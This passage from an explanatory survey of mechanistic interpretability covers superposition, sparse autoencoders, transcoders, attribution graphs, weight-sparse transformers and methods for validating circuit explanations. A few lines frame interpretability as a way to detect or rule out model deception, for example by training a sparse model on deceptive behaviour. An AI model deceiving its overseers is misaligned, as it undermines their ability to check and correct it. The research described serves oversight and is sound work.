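*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to networks that learn operations such as combining two reorderings of a list. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation gave a stronger guarantee for the same length of proof. It also presents a method meant to remove the need to write each proof by hand. The method trains a second network to describe the first one's activations as combinations of learned features, then turns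 that description into a proof. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gives a useful guarantee for a single layer of neurons but none for the whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides a different guarantee. It searches image networks for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation, and proves that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a chosen region of inputs. This rules out circuits that match the network only on the tested examples, but it doesn't explain what the circuit computes.

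### One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues tried to explain one behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 small. It has about 124 million weights, over 500 times as many as the network for addition. The model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious mistake is "John".

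Wang and colleagues found that a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads is mainly responsible for its answer. They sorted these heads into seven kinds, including duplicate-token heads, which detect that John has appeared before. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same thing by another route, using what came just before each word. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then steer attention away from the repeated name, so that name-mover heads copy the other name, Mary.

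The last two kinds are harder to explain. Negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, and backup name movers mostly start copying the name when someone disables the regular ones. Because of the backups, an experimenter who disabled only the regular name movers might wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the model prefers Mary to John. When they replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences, the circuit kept 87% of that preference. That is a good result for a model nobody designed to be readable. But the circuit failed some of their harder tests, which looked for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The 87% also covers only the choice between two names, not how the model comes to expect a name there.

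### What the effort bought

Each of these explanations took a team of researchers a lot of work and covers very little. A programmer can write addition modulo 113 in one line, but Nanda and colleagues say that explaining how their network does it took "significant amounts of manual effort". Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. The circuit in GPT-2 small covers one of the enormous number of sentence patterns that the model can continue.

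The researchers also had advantages they wouldn't have with most networks. They knew exactly what the small networks were supposed to compute, and for addition they could use centuries-old mathematics. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists incompleteness and scaling to larger models among the open problems.

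## Why are large models harder to read, and how are they taken apart?

In the network that adds modulo 113, a simple formula describes most of the 512 neurons. Few neurons in a large language model can be described so simply. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron activates, we can't tell which of these things the model has detected, so an explanation that treats it as a "cat neuron" will be wrong when the image shows a car.

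### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features (properties such as "this text is Korean") than it has neurons. The network does this by giving each feature a direction in its activations and letting the directions overlap slightly.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active on nearly every input, the networks stored the two most important ones, each on its own axis, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

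In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the rest are 144 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Its own direction then gives 1, its two neighbours give cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two give cos 144°, or about −0.81. The right answers are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The network can get them by subtracting 0.31, replacing anything negative with zero (an operation called ReLU), and scaling up what is left:

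reading = 1.45 × ReLU(overlap − 0.31)

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, only 1 active | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Reading | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap, 1 and 3 active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So two numbers can hold five features, as long as only one is active at a time. If features 1 and 3 are active together, neither can be read back, and feature 2, which is absent, appears to be active instead. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

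Elhage and colleagues split the loss into the error from leaving features out and the error from interference between stored features. Suppose the five features are equally important, and we activate each one alone and add up the squared errors over the five cases. Storing two features and dropping three gives a total of 3. The pentagon gives 7.5 if the network can't remove negative numbers, because every feature disturbs all four others. With ReLU, which removes them, only the overlaps of 0.31 remain, and the total falls to 0.95 even before the network subtracts anything. This is why superposition often helps an ordinary network but never a purely linear one.

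The pentagon also explains why some neurons are confusing. If the first neuron is the horizontal axis and feature 1 points along it, feature 1 changes that neuron by 1, features 2 and 5 change it by 0.31, and features 3 and 4 change it by −0.81. The neuron responds to all five, although the features may have nothing in common.

A large model can store far more features along nearly perpendicular directions, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can compute with features stored this way, using the absolute value as their example. They suggest that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

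They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Other researchers have found that neurons that respond to unrelated things can form even when there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own, so such neurons don't prove superposition.

### Finding the list of features

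If the hypothesis is right, each activation in a large model is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the problem is to find the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to learn it from recorded activations. For each activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

and training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of f)

The list f has one entry per feature and is usually several times longer than x. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ approximates x as a sum of features. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in rebuilding x. The second part penalizes using many features, and the researchers set its weight λ. They usually also fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise training could halve every entry of f and double every column of D, which would reduce the penalty without reducing the number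 of active features.

Suppose training has found the pentagon's five directions, so that they are the columns of D, and that c is zero. The rows of W are the same directions multiplied by 1.45, and every entry of b is −0.45, so Wx + b is the same reading formula as before. When feature 2 is active with strength 1, the two neurons hold x = (0.31, 0.95). Then Wx + b is (0, 1, 0, −1.62, −1.62), and ReLU turns this into f = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by D gives x̂ = (0.31, 0.95), so the error is zero and the loss is λ.

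The same activation is also the sum of features 1 and 3, each with strength 1.62. That description rebuilds x just as well, but its penalty is 3.24λ, so training favours the one-feature description, which is a sensible guess when features are rarely active. But if features 1 and 3 were the ones active in the model, the SAE would activate feature 2 instead, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

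The penalty also makes SAEs understate how strongly features are present. With λ = 0.2, assigning a feature a strength of 0.9 instead of 1 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. The total, 0.19, is slightly lower than the 0.20 penalty for assigning 1 with no error. Several newer designs avoid this. One drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f, with k typically between 32 and 150.

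Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found more than 4,000 features in 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary. To find out what a feature stands for, people read the texts on which it is most active, or have a language model read them and label the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. It also expresses the hope that a complete list of a model's features might one day guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

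### Why the list is hard to trust

SAEs trained on the same activations from the same model, with only the random starting weights changed, often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues. This suggests that a single SAE doesn't give a complete list of the model's features, since a complete list would be roughly the same each time. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Broad groups of related features are also more stable than single features. Someone who finds an interesting rare feature should therefore check whether it appears in a second run.

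The features on the list also depend on how long researchers let it be. When they allow more entries, a feature often splits. One that responds to "bank" in every sense might become separate features for investment banks and river banks, which is an improvement. Or it might split into detectors for the word in particular contexts, which tell people very little. There doesn't seem to be a length at which the splitting stops and leaves one true list.

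A worse problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by perpendicular directions. On the word "short", both are present with strength 1, so the penalty for using both is 2λ. The SAE can instead learn one direction for "short" that already includes "starts with S". That direction needs a strength of only 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", though it still works on other words. Anyone using it to detect words starting with S would miss some of them for no visible reason.

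In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10% and 50% of the features almost never activate, and others nearly duplicate one another. Better training reduces both faults. Splitting and absorption are harder to remove because they result from rewarding short descriptions of activations, and a short description need not match the parts that the model uses.

### Simple methods that do better

SAEs might still be useful if they helped with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, did better than detectors built from SAE features, particularly on kinds of text that weren't in the training examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

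AxBench, a set of tests that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, pointed the same way. It compared methods for detecting a given concept in a text and for steering a model, which means making it write about the concept. With an SAE, people steer by adding a feature's direction to the activations. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any other method, and retraining the model on examples came second. For detection, even the difference between a model's average activations with and without the concept beat SAEs. (Principal component analysis, an old method that looks for the directions in which the data vary most, did worse than SAEs on both tasks.)

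These are fair tests of tools for handling a known concept, and SAEs did worse than the alternatives. The most common reply is that people should use SAEs for something else. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it needs labelled examples. This reply seems right, but it defends SAEs only as a tool that can be useful while missing some concepts. A guarantee of safety would need a complete list.

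Barez and colleagues describe two older statistical methods that by 2026 had done about as well as SAEs at finding features. One writes activations as sums of parts whose amounts are never negative, and it matched SAEs in small tests. The other, independent component analysis, looks for directions whose strengths vary independently. Early studies found no advantage in it, but a 2026 study attributes this to poor implementations and reports results comparable to those of SAEs. These comparisons don't yet cover the largest models. If methods with such different assumptions all find readable features, a feature's readability is weak evidence that the network uses it.

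Researchers have also tried changing the model to suit the list of features. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which a language model and its SAE were trained together under a rule that kept the feature directions perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description, so feature 2 can't be confused with features 1 and 3. The drawback is that people end up explaining a modified model.

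### From states to steps

Even a perfect list of features would only describe the state of a network at one point, not how a layer turns one set of features into another. A transcoder is meant to capture that step. It has the same equations as an SAE, except that x is the input to a layer of neurons and the loss compares x̂ with the layer's output. In the toy network for distance, an SAE on the two neurons would learn to rebuild their values, 3 and 0, from those same values, while a transcoder would learn to produce the output, 3, from the inputs 7 and 4.

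Each transcoder feature has one direction that it reads from and another that it writes to. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers read from that total. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is therefore the first feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes to and the direction the later one reads from. If the strength is 2 and the overlap is 0.5, the effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

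In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to its own layer and every later one. This keeps the traced circuits short, because later layers don't need copies of a feature just to pass it on. But these transcoders take a lot of computing to train. An 18-layer model needs 171 sets of writing weights, and a 36-layer model needs 666. Training the transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights, took about 3,800 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors.

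With these, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record how its attention heads distributed their attention, along with some scaling factors.
2. They run the transcoders on the same prompt and note which features are active at each word.
3. For each layer, they subtract the transcoders' output from the real output. The difference becomes an error term, which they add back so that the totals match the original exactly.
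4. They hold the attention and the scaling factors fixed, and calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input word on every later feature and on the scores of possible next words.
5. They remove the weak connections and group similar features until a person can read the graph.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the score for "Paris" is 10. A graph might show that a feature for France contributed 5, a feature for naming a capital contributed 3, and error terms contributed the other 2. (The numbers are invented.) Because everything else is fixed, the contributions add up exactly, and the researcher can then look for what activated the feature for France. According to the description of *circuit-tracer*, a program for drawing these graphs, error terms affect other parts of the graph, but the graph doesn't show where they came from.

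The exact match on a single prompt can therefore make the transcoders seem more accurate than they are. Without the error terms and other values taken from the original model, they copy it much less accurately. In an 18-layer model, completely replacing the activations with the transcoders' versions left the most likely next word unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. Small errors can build up because later layers work from the flawed outputs of earlier ones.

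Another limitation is that the graph treats attention as fixed, so it can show that an attention head moved information about France to the last word, but not why the head attended to "France". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show which pairs of features made one word attend to another. Many heads often share the work, so this part of the graph is rarely simple.

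Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The release let outsiders try the method on models whose weights are public, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications by researchers from five organisations. Each graph explains only one prompt. Researchers would like a single description that covers all prompts, but the connections between transcoder features become noisy when read directly from the weights.

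### Taking the weights apart

The methods so far describe activations or build a copy of a layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that circuits found through such a copy may reflect the researchers' chosen features as well as the model's own mechanism. One response is to decompose the weights themselves.

Researchers proposed two versions of this in 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both try to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. In the toy network for distance, the six weights are the sum of two components, one containing the three weights attached to the first neuron and the other containing the three attached to the second. For inputs 7 and 4, the output is still 3 if the second component is deleted.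 For 4 and 7, the first can be deleted instead, so each component is a small piece of program that is needed only for some inputs.

In this example, the components line up with the neurons. In a larger network, a component could span many neurons and share them with many other components, so the method doesn't need neurons that each have a single meaning. It also aims to explain the network's own weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. But someone has to define "simple", and a different definition may give different components.

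The approach is newer than SAEs and has produced fewer results on large models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) attempts to find circuits by breaking up weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), published a month earlier, treats finding a readable breakdown of an ordinary model's weights as an open problem.

### Training with most weights at zero

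People can also try to prevent superposition from forming. An early attempt in 2022 made the neurons in a layer compete, so that strong activations suppressed weak ones. As a result, more of the neurons each represented a single feature. But the restriction mostly moved the superposition elsewhere, because the model kept many other features in weak activations, which a later rescaling step made strong enough to use.

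Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table of weights to zero, and they gradually kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with just a few connections can't easily take part in dozens of unrelated computations.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

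The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. A programmer might well have solved the task this way. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

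Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two when one list is inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists, because extra text dilutes the average. When tested, the full model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a good score on the original task, because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had seen.

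However, Gao and colleagues chose their three circuits because they looked simple, and each still took about a day to work through. The bracket circuit is part of a denser region, with about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model when every part is counted. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role, far more than in an ordinary model used for comparison. Even so, one weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

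A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights, nearly all of them nonzero. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

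They therefore also trained a small sparse model to interpret an existing ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer so that the sparse model had to follow the same computation. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Copying everything a leading model does would take too much computation, so they suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow range of worrying behaviour, such as deception.

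## How can one tell whether an explanation of a network is right?

An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong about the network. Researchers usually check an explanation by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the result matches the explanation's prediction. A wrong explanation can pass some of these tests much more easily than others. Compact proofs are a stricter check, but so far they work only for very small networks.

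### Removing a part

Suppose a toy network has three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if A and B are both 1 or if C is 1. Neuron 1 computes A + B − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1. Neuron 2 does the same. The network adds the two neurons' outputs and C, and answers yes if the total is above zero.

The simplest test is ablation. There are eight possible inputs, and different ablations cause different numbers of errors:

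| Change to the network | Errors on the eight inputs |
|---|---|
| Set neuron 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Set neuron 2 to 0 | 0 |
| Set both neurons to 0 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to its average, 0.25 | 3 |

Each of the two neurons is a backup for the other, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, so setting either one to zero on its own causes no errors. Someone who tests them only one at a time might conclude that neither does anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such backups as one of the main reasons why causal experiments mislead, and notes that researchers call this the "hydra effect".

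Even setting both neurons to zero causes only one error, when A and B are 1 and C is 0. An experimenter whose examples all had C = 1 would have missed that error.

The replacement value matters too. If neuron 1 is fixed at its average, 0.25, the total is always above zero, so the network outputs yes for every input. But neuron 1 never has that value in normal use, so we can learn little from these errors about what it does.

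### Copying activations from another input

Activation patching avoids such artificial values by copying an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, bases all its tests on this kind of change.

In the toy network, the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 gives no. If we copy in neuron 1's value from a run with A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the answer changes to yes, so neuron 1 matters. The same is true of neuron 2. But if we copy neuron 1's value from the first run into the second, the answer stays yes, because neuron 2 is still 1. A careful experimenter therefore patches in both directions, and patches groups of parts as well as single ones.

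Trying every group of connections is impossible in a large model, and even patching each connection separately takes too many runs. Researchers often use gradients instead to estimate the effects of all the connections from a few runs. These estimates can be inaccurate. They can also miss backups because, like separate patches, they consider one connection at a time.

### Running the explanation alongside the network

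Patching can show that neuron 1 affects the answer without showing what the neuron represents. Causal abstraction also tests what the neuron represents. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program, says which part of the network corresponds to each step, and makes the same change in the program and the network. If the explanation is right, their answers should still match.

For the toy network, the program could be:

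P = A and B

answer = P or C

To test the claim that P corresponds to both neurons together, we take two inputs and copy P from the program's run on one into its run on the other. We do the same with both neurons in the network, then compare the answers. The program and the network agree on all 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs of inputs.

Now suppose someone claims that P is neuron 1 alone. This is wrong, but the answers still agree on 58 of the 64 pairs, or 91%. The score is high because the copying should leave the answer unchanged on 52 of the pairs. On the other 12, where it should change the answer, the claim is right only six times. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the test includes enough pairs that could expose a mistake.

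The test can also distinguish between programs that always give the same answers. For example, "(A or C) and (B or C)" is logically equivalent to "(A and B) or C", but its step "A or C" is 1 when only A is on and 0 when only B is on. The network's two neurons are zero in both cases, so they can't represent that step.

Mueller and colleagues applied this test to the idea that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If some part of the model represents the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With the best match they found, Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases, and the smaller Gemma 2 did so in 44%. The idea may be only partly right, or the search may have missed where the models represent the carry. An explanation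 of how these models answer multiple-choice science questions did better. According to this explanation, the models first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. With the best match for the position, Gemma 2 gave the predicted answer in 88% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 84%.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

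They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates by treating one range of each neuron's activations as 0 and another as 1. They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from a program and looking for neurons that could represent its steps. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the depth they allowed. They tested only two of these programs and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with a perfect score on the causal abstraction test, including some for each program.

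The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from programs. The search from circuits never found exactly one explanation for a network, and the search from programs did so for fewer than 2% of them.

These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same program in different neurons, such as "neuron 1 computes A and B" and "neuron 2 computes A and B" in the toy network. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from small random noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model faces far more varied inputs and has to use its weights for many tasks at once. In the experiments, networks trained on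 several logic gates together had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline stopped at about four gates.

The problem also occurs in networks that do more than compute logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation may not settle which is right, because several may be equally simple. Neurons 1 and 2, for example, are identical, so simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

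### When two explanations count as the same

If many explanations fit a network, it would help to know which of them really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method is meant to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

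They alter parts of each network outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged, and compare the activations of the resulting copies. If the two networks work differently, copies of the same network should resemble each other more than they resemble copies of the other. If both work the same way, copies of the same network should be closer to each other only about half the time. The score runs from 0, when a network's own copies are always closer, to 1, when they are closer exactly half the time.

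To test the method on networks with known answers, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers made from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method also detected the broad similarity between different ways of sorting.

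On the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But someone must identify the circuit first, and if that circuit is wrong, the altered copies may not share an interpretation.

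### Is one correct explanation necessary?

One reply is that people don't need a unique explanation. If every explanation in a family predicts the network's behaviour and helps control it, people can use whichever is most convenient. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole family, which for two backup neurons would mean saying that either is enough.

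This is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict what the unmodified toy network will do, since "neuron 1 does it" and "neuron 2 does it" give the same predictions for all eight inputs. But someone who wants to stop the network from detecting that A and B are both 1 would delete neuron 1 under the first explanation and neuron 2 under the second, and neither deletion would work. The same could happen to someone trying to remove a dangerous ability from a language model. In a larger network, explanations that agree on every tested input may also disagree on new ones. So a family of explanations is fine if its members agree about the cases and changes that people care about, and researchers have to check that they do.

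### Readable features from random networks

Another way to test an explanation is to apply the method that produced it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations.

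Researchers measured how readable a feature is by having one language model describe the texts that activate it. A model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In many cases, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. When the researchers kept a trained model's weights but gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell nearly to chance.

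The likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. Even in a random network, the word "bank" produces similar activations whenever it appears, so an SAE can learn a readable feature for "bank". Measuring the range of words each feature responded to did distinguish the networks. Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words in every layer, while features from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

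In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the language model, keeping that part at or near its random starting values during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. In one version, however, the feature directions could move as long as they kept an overlap of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This still allows the SAE to learn, since a direction can have an overlap of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a real feature.

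Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about 50 in every 1,000 spots with no real response pass by chance.

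*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems and needs statistical tests to catch them. A researcher would apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and count how often a copy scores at least as well as the trained network. If there are 20 copies and the trained network outscores them all, the chance of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

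The paper tries this on probes that use the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the test did not distinguish the trained network from 100 random copies on any layer. Presumably the words of a review reveal much about whether it is positive, and random layers preserve some of that information. But in a test on the locations of places, the final layers of a trained Pythia model did better than random layers, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its representations of single words contained.

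These controls show that reading something in a network's activations doesn't prove that the network learned or used it, although this is a common inference. They don't show that all the features found in trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly deny claiming this. They also barely weaken explanations such as those of modular addition or the quotation-mark circuit, because the main evidence for these is that changing particular parts spoils or redirects a skill, which a random network doesn't have.

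Causal tests can also produce false positives. If researchers allow a very flexible translation between the steps of a program and a network's activations, they can find a match even in a random network. If the explanation fits a trained network better than random ones, that shows only that training made a difference, not that the explanation of the difference is right.

### Benchmarks with known answers

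One can test a method directly on a network whose workings are already known. The 600 transformers that Sun and Toneva built from handwritten programs are an example. Mueller and colleagues included another in MIB, a small model trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method, which uses gradients, scored 81%, and random ranking scored 44%. Patching each connection separately scored only 28%, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that patching did worse than expected on some tests because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because separate effects may not predict what happens when several connections change together.

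Nobody knows the true circuits of the four ordinary language models in MIB, so there the benchmark measures faithfulness instead:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. For "nothing", every part of the model takes its activation from another input, and for "circuit", only the parts outside the circuit do. If the full model scores 4, "nothing" scores −4 and "circuit" scores 3, faithfulness is 7/8, or about 88%. MIB repeats this for circuits of many sizes, so that a method can't do well just by choosing a convenient size.

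Gradient-based methods did best overall on these models, too. For finding the part of a model that represents a given variable, searching directly for a direction worked best, and SAE features were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants found better circuits by combining several methods. Other entrants scored much higher at locating variables by using more flexible translations, which makes a comparison with random networks more important.

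Benchmarks with known answers can show that a method fails, but success on them is weaker evidence that it works. The benchmark networks contain a readable program by design, and an ordinary trained network may not have one.

### Five things to measure

Researchers who study SAEs, circuits and probes still report different measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Barez and colleagues therefore propose that they all report on the same five dimensions:

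| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match real effects? | Compare the scores with the results of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the inputs on which the identified parts have a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the work with new random seeds or reworded prompts |
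| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Remove the parts, keep only those parts, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Compare people's predictions of the network with and without it |

They also want researchers to compare their results with simple alternatives, such as random parts of the same size, and to report failures. They say a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

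The toy network shows why a single score is not enough. If we remove neuron 2, neuron 1 and the input C still give every right answer, so neuron 1 looks sufficient for detecting that A and B are both 1. But removing only neuron 1 causes no errors either, so its necessity score is zero. The necessity score for both neurons together depends on which inputs we test. It is 12.5% over all eight inputs, because removing both neurons causes one error, but 100% on the single input where the answer depends on them.

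Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones, that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that measuring all five dimensions may cost too much for large studies. Tests with people are especially slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, because experts in other fields may not understand an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers.

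## How much of the largest models can be read today?

Researchers can now follow some of the steps inside commercial language models, on some prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers used a set of 30 million features to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. They then changed features in the original model to test whether the effects matched the graphs.

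### Dallas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

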